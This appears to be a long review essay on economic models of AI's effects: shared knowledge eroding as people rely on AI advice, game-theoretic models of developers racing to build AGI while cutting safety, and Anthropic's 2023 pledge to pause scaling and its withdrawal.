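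Y = 1/σ² + λ_I·e + τ_A

Here σ² is the variance of people's situations, so 1/σ² is the precision of a guess made without effort or advice. The person's effort to learn is e, and each unit of effort adds λ_I to precision. The precision of the AI's advice is τ_A. Because the terms add together, advice can replace effort.

A person gets their own case right if their estimate falls within one unit of the truth. The probability of this is G(Y) = 2Φ(√Y) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Shared knowledge has its own precision, X, and gives a probability G(X) of getting the general part right. Leaving out a constant, the person's expected payoff is

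U = Δ_G·G(X) + Δ_X·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

Δ_G is the value of getting only the general part right, and Δ_X is the extra value of getting both parts right. The two add up to 1. Getting only the personal part right is worth nothing. The last term is the cost of effort, and α, which is greater than 1, determines how steeply it rises.

People choose the effort that maximizes this payoff. More shared knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because people can do more with what they learn about themselves, while better AI advice makes effort less worthwhile. Each person's own contribution to shared knowledge is too small to affect their payoff, so they ignore it. But their contributions together determine what the next generation of users inherits:

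1/X_next = 1/(X + λ_G·E) + Σ²

E is the community's total effort, and λ_G is the precision that each unit of effort adds to shared knowledge. Σ² measures how much the world changes from one generation to the next, for instance because new diseases or financial products appear. These changes make old knowledge less accurate, so people have to keep learning to maintain the same level of knowledge.

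### A worked case

Suppose Δ_X = 1, Δ_G = 0, λ_I = σ = 1 and α = 2, and shared knowledge is high enough that G(X) is about 1. Without AI, a person's best level of effort is about 0.20, which gives them a precision of 1.2 and a 73 per cent chance of success. Subtracting 0.02 for the effort leaves a payoff of about 0.71.

Now suppose AI offers advice with a precision of 3. The person's optimal effort falls by 87 per cent to about 0.027, the chance of success rises to 96 per cent, and the payoff rises to about 0.95. The person is much better off and has made no mistake by working less.

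This is only the first step, because the community's total effort has also fallen by 87 per cent. The next steps depend on how fast knowledge goes out of date and how well people pool it. The table shows the results for three levels of AI precision when Σ² is 0.02 and λ_G times the number of people is 20, starting from the community's shared knowledge before AI.

| AI precision τ_A | Effort at first | Payoff at first | Shared knowledge X in the long run | Payoff in the long run |
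|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 12.3 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.95 | 4.8 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.52 |

With a precision of 3, people lose more than half of their shared knowledge and still end up far better off than they were without AI. With a precision of 10, they eventually end up worse off, though on these numbers it takes more than forty generations of users for the payoff to fall below the 0.71 they had without AI. Even then, a person who was alone in refusing the advice would do worse still, because they would inherit the same depleted knowledge.

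### When knowledge collapses

In the worked case, shared knowledge shrinks but never disappears. Whether it can disappear depends on how strongly people respond when effort becomes less rewarding. If the reward for effort falls by 1 per cent, effort falls by about 1/(α − 1) per cent, which is 1 per cent in the worked case. Acemoglu and colleagues show that collapse becomes self-sustaining only if effort falls by more than 4 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in the reward, which requires α to be below 1.25. A 10 per cent fall in the reward would then cut effort by more than a third.

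The number 4 comes from the case where little shared knowledge, X, is left. Keeping X from falling further takes effort proportional to X², but people choose effort proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). If α is below 1.25, this power is greater than 2, so as X falls, effort shrinks faster than the amount needed and the remaining knowledge disappears.

Even without AI, such a community can have a tipping point in its shared knowledge. If knowledge starts above that point, it settles at a high level, and if it starts below, it falls to zero. More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet. If advice becomes more accurate than that, knowledge falls to zero no matter how much there was at the start.

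*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that no one has measured this crucial response of effort to its reward. A figure above 4 seems high for professions such as medicine, where, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, years of compulsory training keep learning above a minimum. It may be more realistic for people who look up spreadsheet formulas, since they may stop learning them altogether once a chatbot can write them.

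Welfare can fall even without such a strong response. As long as people's situations don't vary too much (σ² no higher than about 2.4), long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to some point and then falls. For some values of the other parameters, the best accuracy is zero. Very accurate advice does harm because the gains from accuracy run out, while each further loss of shared knowledge hurts more as less remains.

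### Making advice worse on purpose

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could protect learning by adding random noise to AI recommendations. Reducing their precision from 10 to 3, for example, would require noise with a variance of about 0.23 (1/3 − 1/10). If shared knowledge is in danger of collapsing, they propose two stages. The regulator would first suppress personalized recommendations entirely, so that people go back to learning for themselves, and then restore the recommendations with a permanent cap on their accuracy. The first stage works only if shared knowledge is still high enough to recover without AI.

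This would be very hard to do well. In a very large community with α below 1.25, the best accuracy is more than 80 per cent of the accuracy that causes collapse. A regulator would have to aim for a level fairly close to the one that causes collapse, without knowing exactly what either level is.

The cap would also harm people immediately. In the worked example, reducing AI precision from 10 to 3 raises the share of users who get their own case wrong from about 1 in 1,000 to 45 in 1,000. If the advice is medical, some of them could die so that later generations have better knowledge. Patients would look for a more accurate model, and if only one developer accepted the cap, it would lose them to its rivals. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* calls the cap politically infeasible, which seems right.

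Better pooling of what people learn is a more attractive remedy, since it always raises long-run welfare in the model. Public forums and open repositories already do this. AI can also combine many people's knowledge, but *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) finds that a single global AI system isn't necessarily the best way. In their model, replacing specialized local systems with a global one worsens learning about at least one subject. If a system updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data can reliably improve learning across different environments.

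### Which assumptions produce the collapse

The model depends heavily on the assumption that personal knowledge is worthless by itself. This often holds for a doctor, who can't do much with a patient's symptoms without understanding the disease. But someone who notices that milk makes them ill can stop drinking it without knowing anything about digestion. If personal knowledge has some value by itself, people will make some effort to learn even when X is zero. That effort also produces general knowledge, so the community can no longer get stuck at zero, though shared knowledge could still fall a long way.

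The people in the model also live for only one period, and each generation faces new personal circumstances. Real people can use what they learn about a chronic illness for decades, so they have more reason to make the effort to learn it. But a chatbot with memory can also keep using what it has learned about them, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and produces general knowledge only as a by-product. Real societies include people whose main role is to teach or to look after what others know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in anthropologists' accounts of human evolution helped younger relatives survive and passed on what they had learned. AI advice doesn't remove these people's reason for doing this work, because they weren't doing it to solve their own problems.

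Mathematically, such people add a constant to X + λ_G·E. Robbins is right that even a small constant prevents shared knowledge from falling to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues had already shown this for synthetic data, meaning new information that AI generates without human effort. But they also showed that more accurate personal advice still lowers shared knowledge even with this constant, so the size of the contribution matters.

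The addition to shared knowledge doesn't necessarily have to be large. In the worked case, people added about 4 units of precision in each generation before AI arrived. Suppose that teachers, AI systems or both add a constant 0.4, a tenth as much. With advice of precision 10, this raises the long-run payoff from 0.52 to 0.96. People would get slightly less, 0.94, with advice of precision 3, so a regulator who capped precision at 3 would make them worse off. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how much the case for less accurate advice depends on AI discovering very little.

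The discoveries AI systems make in 2026 therefore count against the basic model, at least where other people can check and use them. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create new knowledge in games, algorithm design and formal proofs, where software can test the answer. A collapse of shared knowledge is hard to imagine in mathematics if AI keeps producing correct proofs and its developers publish them. But a new theorem doesn't help a doctor treat an unfamiliar disease. In fields where checking takes years of trials or observation, AI can produce claims much faster than anyone can test them.

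Training a model on unchecked output from earlier models can make its output less accurate and less varied, a problem researchers call model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) studies people who can do a joint task themselves, leave it to AI or do nothing. In the paper's model, AI's effect on welfare depends on how severe model collapse is and how strong people's incentive to do the task would be without AI. AI seems least likely to reduce welfare where nobody would otherwise have done the task.

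AI might also help people share what they discover. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which the pooling of human knowledge improves exponentially with AI accuracy, at a rate η. If η is below 1/(2(α − 1)), or 0.5 in the worked case, shared knowledge still approaches zero as advice becomes extremely accurate. They don't estimate η, so this shows only that better pooling might fail to prevent the loss.

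### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, is the best-known real example. A 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs found that activity fell by 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most. Other researchers found that the loss was mainly among newer users, while experienced contributors stayed active.

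The number of posts can fall by a quarter without new knowledge falling as much. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examines questions from 2020 to 2025, from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. The fall in easy questions was almost entirely in topics where the site already had plenty of material. Difficult questions increased, whether or not there was much material on the topic. If the site already had good answers to most of the missing questions, little new knowledge was lost.

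This pattern is consistent with people taking their easy questions to ChatGPT, which probably answers best where it had the most training data. But on topics with large archives, programmers can also find old answers instead of asking, so the site might have received fewer easy questions even without AI. The sharp fall after ChatGPT's release favours the AI explanation, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider the evidence for it strong. However, the increase in difficult questions weakens the case for using Stack Overflow as evidence of a general collapse.

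The departure of newer users could still shrink the supply of experts later, because some of them might have become the people who answer difficult questions. Programmers who solve their problems in private chats also leave no public record. It would take several more years of data to see whether the supply of experts falls.

The decline hasn't occurred everywhere. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examines communities on the discussion site Reddit whose questions a model could answer directly. Its results rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent, while most earlier studies of online communities had reported declines of between 8 and 25 per cent. The main comparison covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release, because in June 2023 many communities restricted posting to protest against Reddit's new prices for access to its data. Even so,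 these communities lost little or no activity over roughly the same months in which Stack Overflow lost a quarter of its own. People may go to Reddit for conversation as well as answers, which would make a chatbot a poorer substitute.

Acemoglu and colleagues report that Liang Lyu and five co-authors (2025) found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar were among those co-authors, so the finding isn't independent support for their model. The drop in writing is more worrying than the drop in reading, which may be harmless if people get the same facts from a chatbot. But the subjects ChatGPT handles best may also be those where Wikipedia's articles were already nearly complete, leaving less to write.

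Counting contributions will also become less informative, because Wikipedia now contains AI-generated text, as Baumann and Akçay point out. The number of edits could stay the same while people contribute much less of what they have learned themselves.

AI developers have an interest in preventing such a decline, since their models learn from what people publish. In 2024, OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow to bring the site's knowledge into its models. But if one developer paid to keep a public forum going, its rivals could often train on the same posts, so each developer would prefer that another paid.

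### Two models of lost skill

Two preprints from 2026 reach a related conclusion, that people adopt more AI than is good for society. They model the skills people lose instead of the knowledge they fail to share. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) considers what happens when AI fails. The debt is work that people have produced with AI and couldn't reproduce or check without it. It does no visible harm until there is an outage, a serious error or a problem beyond the AI's abilities.

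In Meng's model, people estimate the risk of failure from how often failures have happened recently. If each quiet period reduces their estimate by a tenth, ten quiet periods reduce it by about 65 per cent. They then rely more on AI, which increases the real risk. Meng gives three reasons why they rely on it more than they should:

- Each person's use makes a widespread failure more likely, and others bear most of the cost.
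- Society needs people who can check AI's work, but nobody gets the full benefit of remaining one of them.
- When average output rises, everyone else has to use more AI to keep up.

The third reason resembles the competition among parents who buy AI so that their child doesn't fall behind. Some of Meng's other assumptions are harder to accept. In the model, the quality of AI can never exceed a fixed ceiling, and greater use always makes it worse, whereas real AI systems have improved greatly while their use has grown. Meng also assumes that the debt grows faster than skills fade, so the growing danger is partly a result of the assumptions.

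*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) examines people's ability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. People maintain this ability by diagnosing problems and trying out solutions. Battu argues that AI that simply supplies answers reduces this practice, and that below a critical amount of practice the ability disappears. In an illustration with invented parameters, the ability without AI is about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. It declines to 0.5 as AI use approaches 58 per cent of its maximum, and beyond that point it eventually falls to zero.

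Battu emphasizes that taking AI away might not bring the ability back, because it is hard to rebuild once people have very little of it left. With the same parameters, however, recovery fails only if the ability has fallen below about 0.05, so people could lose most of it and still recover on their own after they stopped using AI.

The excess adoption in Battu's model follows almost directly from the assumption that society values future ability more than the individual user does. In the illustration, society gives future ability about 17 times as much weight. Some difference is likely, since other people benefit from having capable colleagues and teachers, but Battu does not measure how large it is.

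In Battu's model, AI can also increase practice, for example by asking users for their own diagnosis before answering, or by suggesting several explanations for them to test. More AI use then raises the ability to adapt. Battu proposes an experiment that would give teams the same AI model through two interfaces, one that answers immediately and one that makes users think first. The experiment would later test both groups on unfamiliar problems without AI.

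## Models of a race between developers

Like chatbot users, AI developers can each make a sensible choice and all end up worse off. A developer that takes more care than its rivals may fall behind, and it would still suffer if a rival's AI caused a catastrophe. Game theorists have built several models of this problem, mostly about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. The models generally show competing developers taking more risk than they would choose together. They differ on whether extra competitors make the race more dangerous and whether trust would be enough to slow it down. Their probabilities of disaster come from invented or borrowed numbers, so they aren't forecasts.

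### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a simple model that many later papers build on or criticize. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

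A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it also adds a percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose complete safety.

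Now suppose each team knows its own capability. A weak team rarely wins, so it has little to lose by making its AI less safe, and it cuts safety to improve its chances. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, each sets s at c/2.

If the teams also know each other's capability, the leader risks losing to a team that chooses less safety. Suppose the leader is 0.5 ahead in capability and chooses a safety level of 0.8. The other team can then win by choosing a level just below 0.3, and it will, because it gets nothing if it loses. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.5, which carries a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

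The table shows the average chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects and mergers. More teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because a larger field is then less likely to be won by a weak team that takes risks.

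The danger of knowing rivals' progress depends on the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which luck also affects who wins. Two teams that learn they are close together still cut safety, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less. In this model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive, and it is often safer in less decisive races.

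Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, the danger grows as the loser's precautions matter more, partly because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take the fewest precautions. Each team also has a reason to leave safety to the other.

### Why the keenest competitor sets the level of risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a weakest-link risk, meaning that the danger depends entirely on the least careful player. Each of N players chooses a level x, and a higher x means less restraint and a more powerful technology. At some unknown critical level, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone. F(x) is the probability that this critical level is no higher than x, so the chance of catastrophe is F(x_max), where x_max is the highest level any player chooses.

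If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α)

The number α measures how much a stronger technology helps. At α = 10, if one of two evenly matched players raises x by 1 per cent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent. Winning is worth π_i to player i, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1. The player's expected payoff is

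U_i = [1 − F(x_max)] · (chance of winning) · π_i − F(x_max)

All the players end up at the same level of restraint. The risk depends on the least restrained player, so a player that shows more restraint than the others lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the risk. It therefore relaxes its restraint until it matches theirs.

The player with the highest π sets the common level, because it has the most to gain from going further. Suppose four developers think a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as winning is good, and a fifth thinks it is only ten times as bad. All five will take as much risk as if they agreed with the fifth, so putting more cautious people in charge of the other four companies would not change how much risk they take.

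For a level x below the maximum to be an equilibrium, the keenest player must have nothing to gain from going slightly higher. This requires

((N − 1)/N²) · α · π/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x)

Here π is the value the keenest player places on winning. The right side, ε(x), is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when x rises by 1 per cent. The left side measures the temptation to raise x further. With π = 0.1 and α = 10, the left side is about 0.24 for two players and 0.16 for five, so five players are less tempted and can settle at a safer level.

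This happens because a small increase gains a developer less when it has more rivals. The 1 per cent increase that gained 2.5 percentage points against one rival gains only 1.6 against four. The loss from a catastrophe hardly changes since, as Polborn points out, the developer is dead however many rivals it had.

If the risk is proportional to x, the formula gives a chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium of 19 per cent for two players and 14 per cent for five. But the formula only ensures that no player can gain from a small change in x. At the 14 per cent level, one of the five could raise x by 10 per cent in one step, which would nearly double its chance of winning, from 20 to 39 per cent. That would raise its expected payoff from −0.118 to −0.116, so 14 per cent isn't an equilibrium. If players can change x by any amount, the figure for five is about 16 per cent. In this example,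 more competitors still make the race safer, but by only about half as much as the formula implies.

Polborn's result applies only if the gain from winning is no greater than the loss from a catastrophe (π ≤ 1), and it concerns only the best equilibrium. Maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because no player can reduce the risk alone. Polborn cites an argument that players in games of this kind settle on the best equilibrium, but this seems optimistic for companies that distrust one another. If α is high enough, maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium, even when the players value winning very little. A developer with no rivals would have no reason to go beyond the safe level, and in this model the greatest danger comes from the arrival of the second competitor.

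### Do more developers mean more danger?

A year later, Polborn co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed, and the risk of doom rises.

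Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and otherwise brings its maker 20. The expected value of making it is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10. But if a rival is about to make it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −25, so it would rather make AGI itself, even though every firm would prefer that nobody did.

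The two papers make different assumptions about whether safety uses up resources. In Polborn's earlier model, restraint uses none, and extra players add no danger unless one is less careful than the rest. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety competes with speed for money, staff and computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in this model, but can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on the size of the market. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may make a race between a few firms safer, so restricting access to computing power doesn't always help.

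The number of competitors also matters if each one can cause a catastrophe independently. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers that choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, so each month of delay lowers the total hazard by some amount. Racing developers stop slowing down when that amount falls to

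N·r + κ·(N − 1)·S

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the main commercial prize, and S is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because a developer that slows down alone reduces only its own share of the hazard, one Nth of the total. In Gan's main example, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. A higher hurdle means faster research, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two developers to 75 with three and 81 with four.

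This version assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. Gan also considers the case where each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The part of the hurdle that comes from the contest then peaks at three developers and falls beyond that, so having more developers can make each one more careful, as in Polborn's model. But in the cases Gan calculates, from one to five developers, total risk still rises with each one added.

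Adding developers can raise the combined risk even if each one is more careful. Two developers that each run an independent 7 per cent risk have a combined risk of 13.5 per cent, while five that each run an independent 5 per cent risk have a combined risk of 22.6 per cent. Real risks wouldn't be fully independent, because developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. But unless their risks are almost perfectly correlated, extra developers add some danger directly, which weakens the case for expecting a crowded race to be safer.

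### What a common rule could achieve

Gan also compares racing with a rule that limits every developer's research equally. In the main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 per cent. Under the rule that is best for the developers jointly, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent.

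Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the developers in the model would race at that speed. The benefits of the common rule depend on those inputs being right and on safety research making steady progress in the extra time. Without that progress, delay would only prolong the danger, and even developers acting together wouldn't slow down.

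Gan also uses the model to separate two causes of the race: competition for a prize that depends on speed, and developers' failure to take full account of the danger their own research adds. Removing only the first would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, and removing only the second would cut it to 33 per cent. Competition therefore looks like the main cause when Gan removes it first, but less so when Gan removes it second.

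Requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces the risk less. If every developer has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent. Developers respond to the lower danger by racing harder, which cancels part of the benefit.

In Gan's model, complete openness would work as well as the common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. Sharing findings is different from only knowing how far a rival has got, which makes the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Real companies would have strong reasons to publish late or withhold their best findings, and Gan acknowledges that either would bring back part of the race. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the companies published.

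### When one developer slows down first

According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one company in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues convincingly commits to a safer pace, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every participant better off. A company may even support regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves it of the pressure to keep up.

Gan finds that when one developer slows down a little, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But when there are at least three developers, each rival's chance of winning also moves closer to one half, where a small lead makes the most difference, so each rival gains more from a further step forward.

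Which effect is larger depends on the ratio of the prize to what each developer keeps if it loses. With N developers, rivals slow down if this ratio is more than N(N − 2). The threshold is zero with two developers, so the rival always slows down, but it rises to three with three developers and eight with four. A commitment that would slow a race between two companies could therefore speed up a race among four.

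Larger cuts by one of Gan's three developers make the others slow down, but only part of the way. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the common pace wouldn't last either. At that pace, another month of delay lowers the hazard by only 0.25 per cent, and a developer acting in its own interest would accept the delay only if it lowered the hazard by at least 8.3 per cent. The promise is credible only if a developer would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by speeding up.

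### Is it a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Trust can keep developers from racing in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Which game they are in depends partly on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to build an AI far more capable than people. If neither does, both get 0. If at least one does, the AI causes doom with probability p, and then both get D. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and only the winner's AI can cause doom. The table shows a developer's expected payoff when W is 10, L is −10 and D is −90.

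| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It waits while its rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5 per cent, building is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, a developer prefers to wait if its rival waits and to build if its rival builds, so this is a stag hunt. The game changes when building alone stops being worthwhile, which happens when

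p > W/(W + |D|)

The dividing line is a 10 per cent chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Anyone who thinks that AI might well cause human extinction could therefore conclude that developers need only assurance that their rivals will also hold back, and that calling the race a prisoner's dilemma is an excuse.

This argument is correct on its own assumptions, but it makes restraint look easier than it is. Just above the dividing line, waiting is the better choice only for a developer that is almost certain its rival will wait too. At p = 11 per cent, it has to be at least 90 per cent sure, and at p = 20 per cent, at least 44 per cent sure. The payoff from losing doesn't affect the dividing line, but it does affect how sure a developer has to be. If losing is worth −50 instead of −10, perhaps because the rival is a hostile country,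 a developer at p = 20 per cent has to be 71 per cent sure instead of 44.

The developers may also disagree about p. As in the earlier two-firm example, one optimist is enough to make both build, which is another form of Polborn's result about the keenest player. Better evidence about the danger might then achieve more than promises, if it persuaded the optimist.

Like the shared loss in the two-firm example, D counts only what the developers lose. Human extinction would kill a company's managers along with everyone else, but a lesser catastrophe might only bankrupt the company. If bankruptcy is only as bad for the company as winning is good, the dividing line is 50 per cent, however great the harm to the public.

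The result also depends on doom being no more likely when both developers build than when only one does. If each AI had its own independent 20 per cent chance of causing doom, a second project would raise the total risk to 36 per cent. Building alongside a rival would then be worth about −32, compared with −26 for waiting. A developer would wait whatever its rival did, so there would be no collective action problem.

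### Building AGI slowly or quickly

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, assumes that someone will certainly build AGI. Two countries choose only how fast to develop it. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. If either speeds up at the expense of safety, both lose c. If only one speeds up, the other has a chance x, below one half, of still finishing first.

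Speeding up alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is less. With A = 90, B = 10 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of two firms dividing a market worth 100.

The choice between slow and fast development greatly changes the argument about doom. In the example with W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90, if AGI carries a 20 per cent chance of doom even when both developers are careful, each expects a payoff of −18. If one speeds up, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 per cent. When its haste adds one percentage point to the risk of doom, its payoff rises to about −15, so it will speed up. When haste adds ten points, its payoff falls to −23.5, so it will hold back as long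 as its rival does. Speeding up and holding back give equal payoffs when haste adds about four points.

Two developers can agree that doom is 20 per cent likely and still be in a prisoner's dilemma, because the dilemma depends on how much of that risk comes from haste. Companies that have already decided to build AGI face a question closer to the one in the RAND model. A company that expects its rivals to build AGI anyway has little reason to count the whole risk against its own decision.

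### Repetition and verification

Countries and companies can change course as they learn what others are doing, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. If one side speeds up, the other can punish it by speeding up too, but only if AGI hasn't arrived yet.

In the earlier two-firm game with a shared loss of 15, each firm gets 50 if both hold back and 35 if both race, while a firm that speeds up alone gets 55. Suppose the firms earn the same from their ordinary products whatever they choose, and a firm can speed up unnoticed for one round. If AGI arrives in that round, the firm gets 55. If not, both firms race and it gets 35. Speeding up is better than holding back only if AGI has more than a 75 per cent chance of arriving in that round, so restraint can last as long as both firms think AGI is still some way off.

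Slow detection weakens the threat of punishment. If AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in each round and the rival needs four rounds to notice cheating, the chance that AGI arrives before any punishment is 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). Cheating is then the better strategy, but it wouldn't be if the rival noticed after one round. Abraham and colleagues therefore consider verification essential even when both sides would prefer to hold back.

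Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model in which two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader stops some distance above the safe level and waits for its rival or safety knowledge to catch up.

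Whether the firms race or show restraint depends on how dangerous it is to develop AI faster than safety progresses. Of the two outcomes, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only restraint is when it is high. In between, both are equilibria, and the firms' expectations affect which one occurs. Faster safety progress and greater patience both favour restraint.

In this model, racing is sometimes in the firms' joint interest. Suppose their profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced and by 5 per cent if both kept pace with safety. If racing brings a constant risk of disaster, they are jointly better off holding back only when that risk is above 5 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, both would prefer to race, although the chance of disaster over ten years would be about 26 per cent. The firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that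 restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the losses to society.

In an extension of the model, firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed period before releasing them. A longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Slow detection can also discourage a firm from stopping first. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops is worse off the longer its rival takes to notice and stop as well, and in one equilibrium both race forever.

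Verification doesn't require telling competitors how capable a developer's models are, so it can avoid the problem identified earlier, that developers cut safety when they know how close their rivals are. An independent inspector could see both the developer's pace and its models' capabilities, and report only whether the developer had broken the agreed limit.

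## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal

A developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause anyway if its safeguards weren't ready. It withdrew that pledge in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. Whether the withdrawal makes the world safer depends largely on what rivals would have done during a pause, which nobody has measured.

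### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but probably couldn't cause a catastrophe. It used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself.

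Higher levels required stronger safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them. Before the model's release, experts had to try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from it. If Anthropic became able to build a model before these safeguards were ready, it would "pause the scaling" or delay the release.

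To know when to stop, Anthropic would test a model for warning signs each time its effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as computing power, had grown fourfold. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough that a model would trigger them before its effective compute came within a factor of six of the dangerous level. A model that just missed triggering one test would have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, which was still below that level. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It would resume only once the safeguards were ready or it had found that the test was too cautious.

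Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the commitment to pause as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. The company was adopting it on its own but wanted all developers of the most capable models to do something similar.

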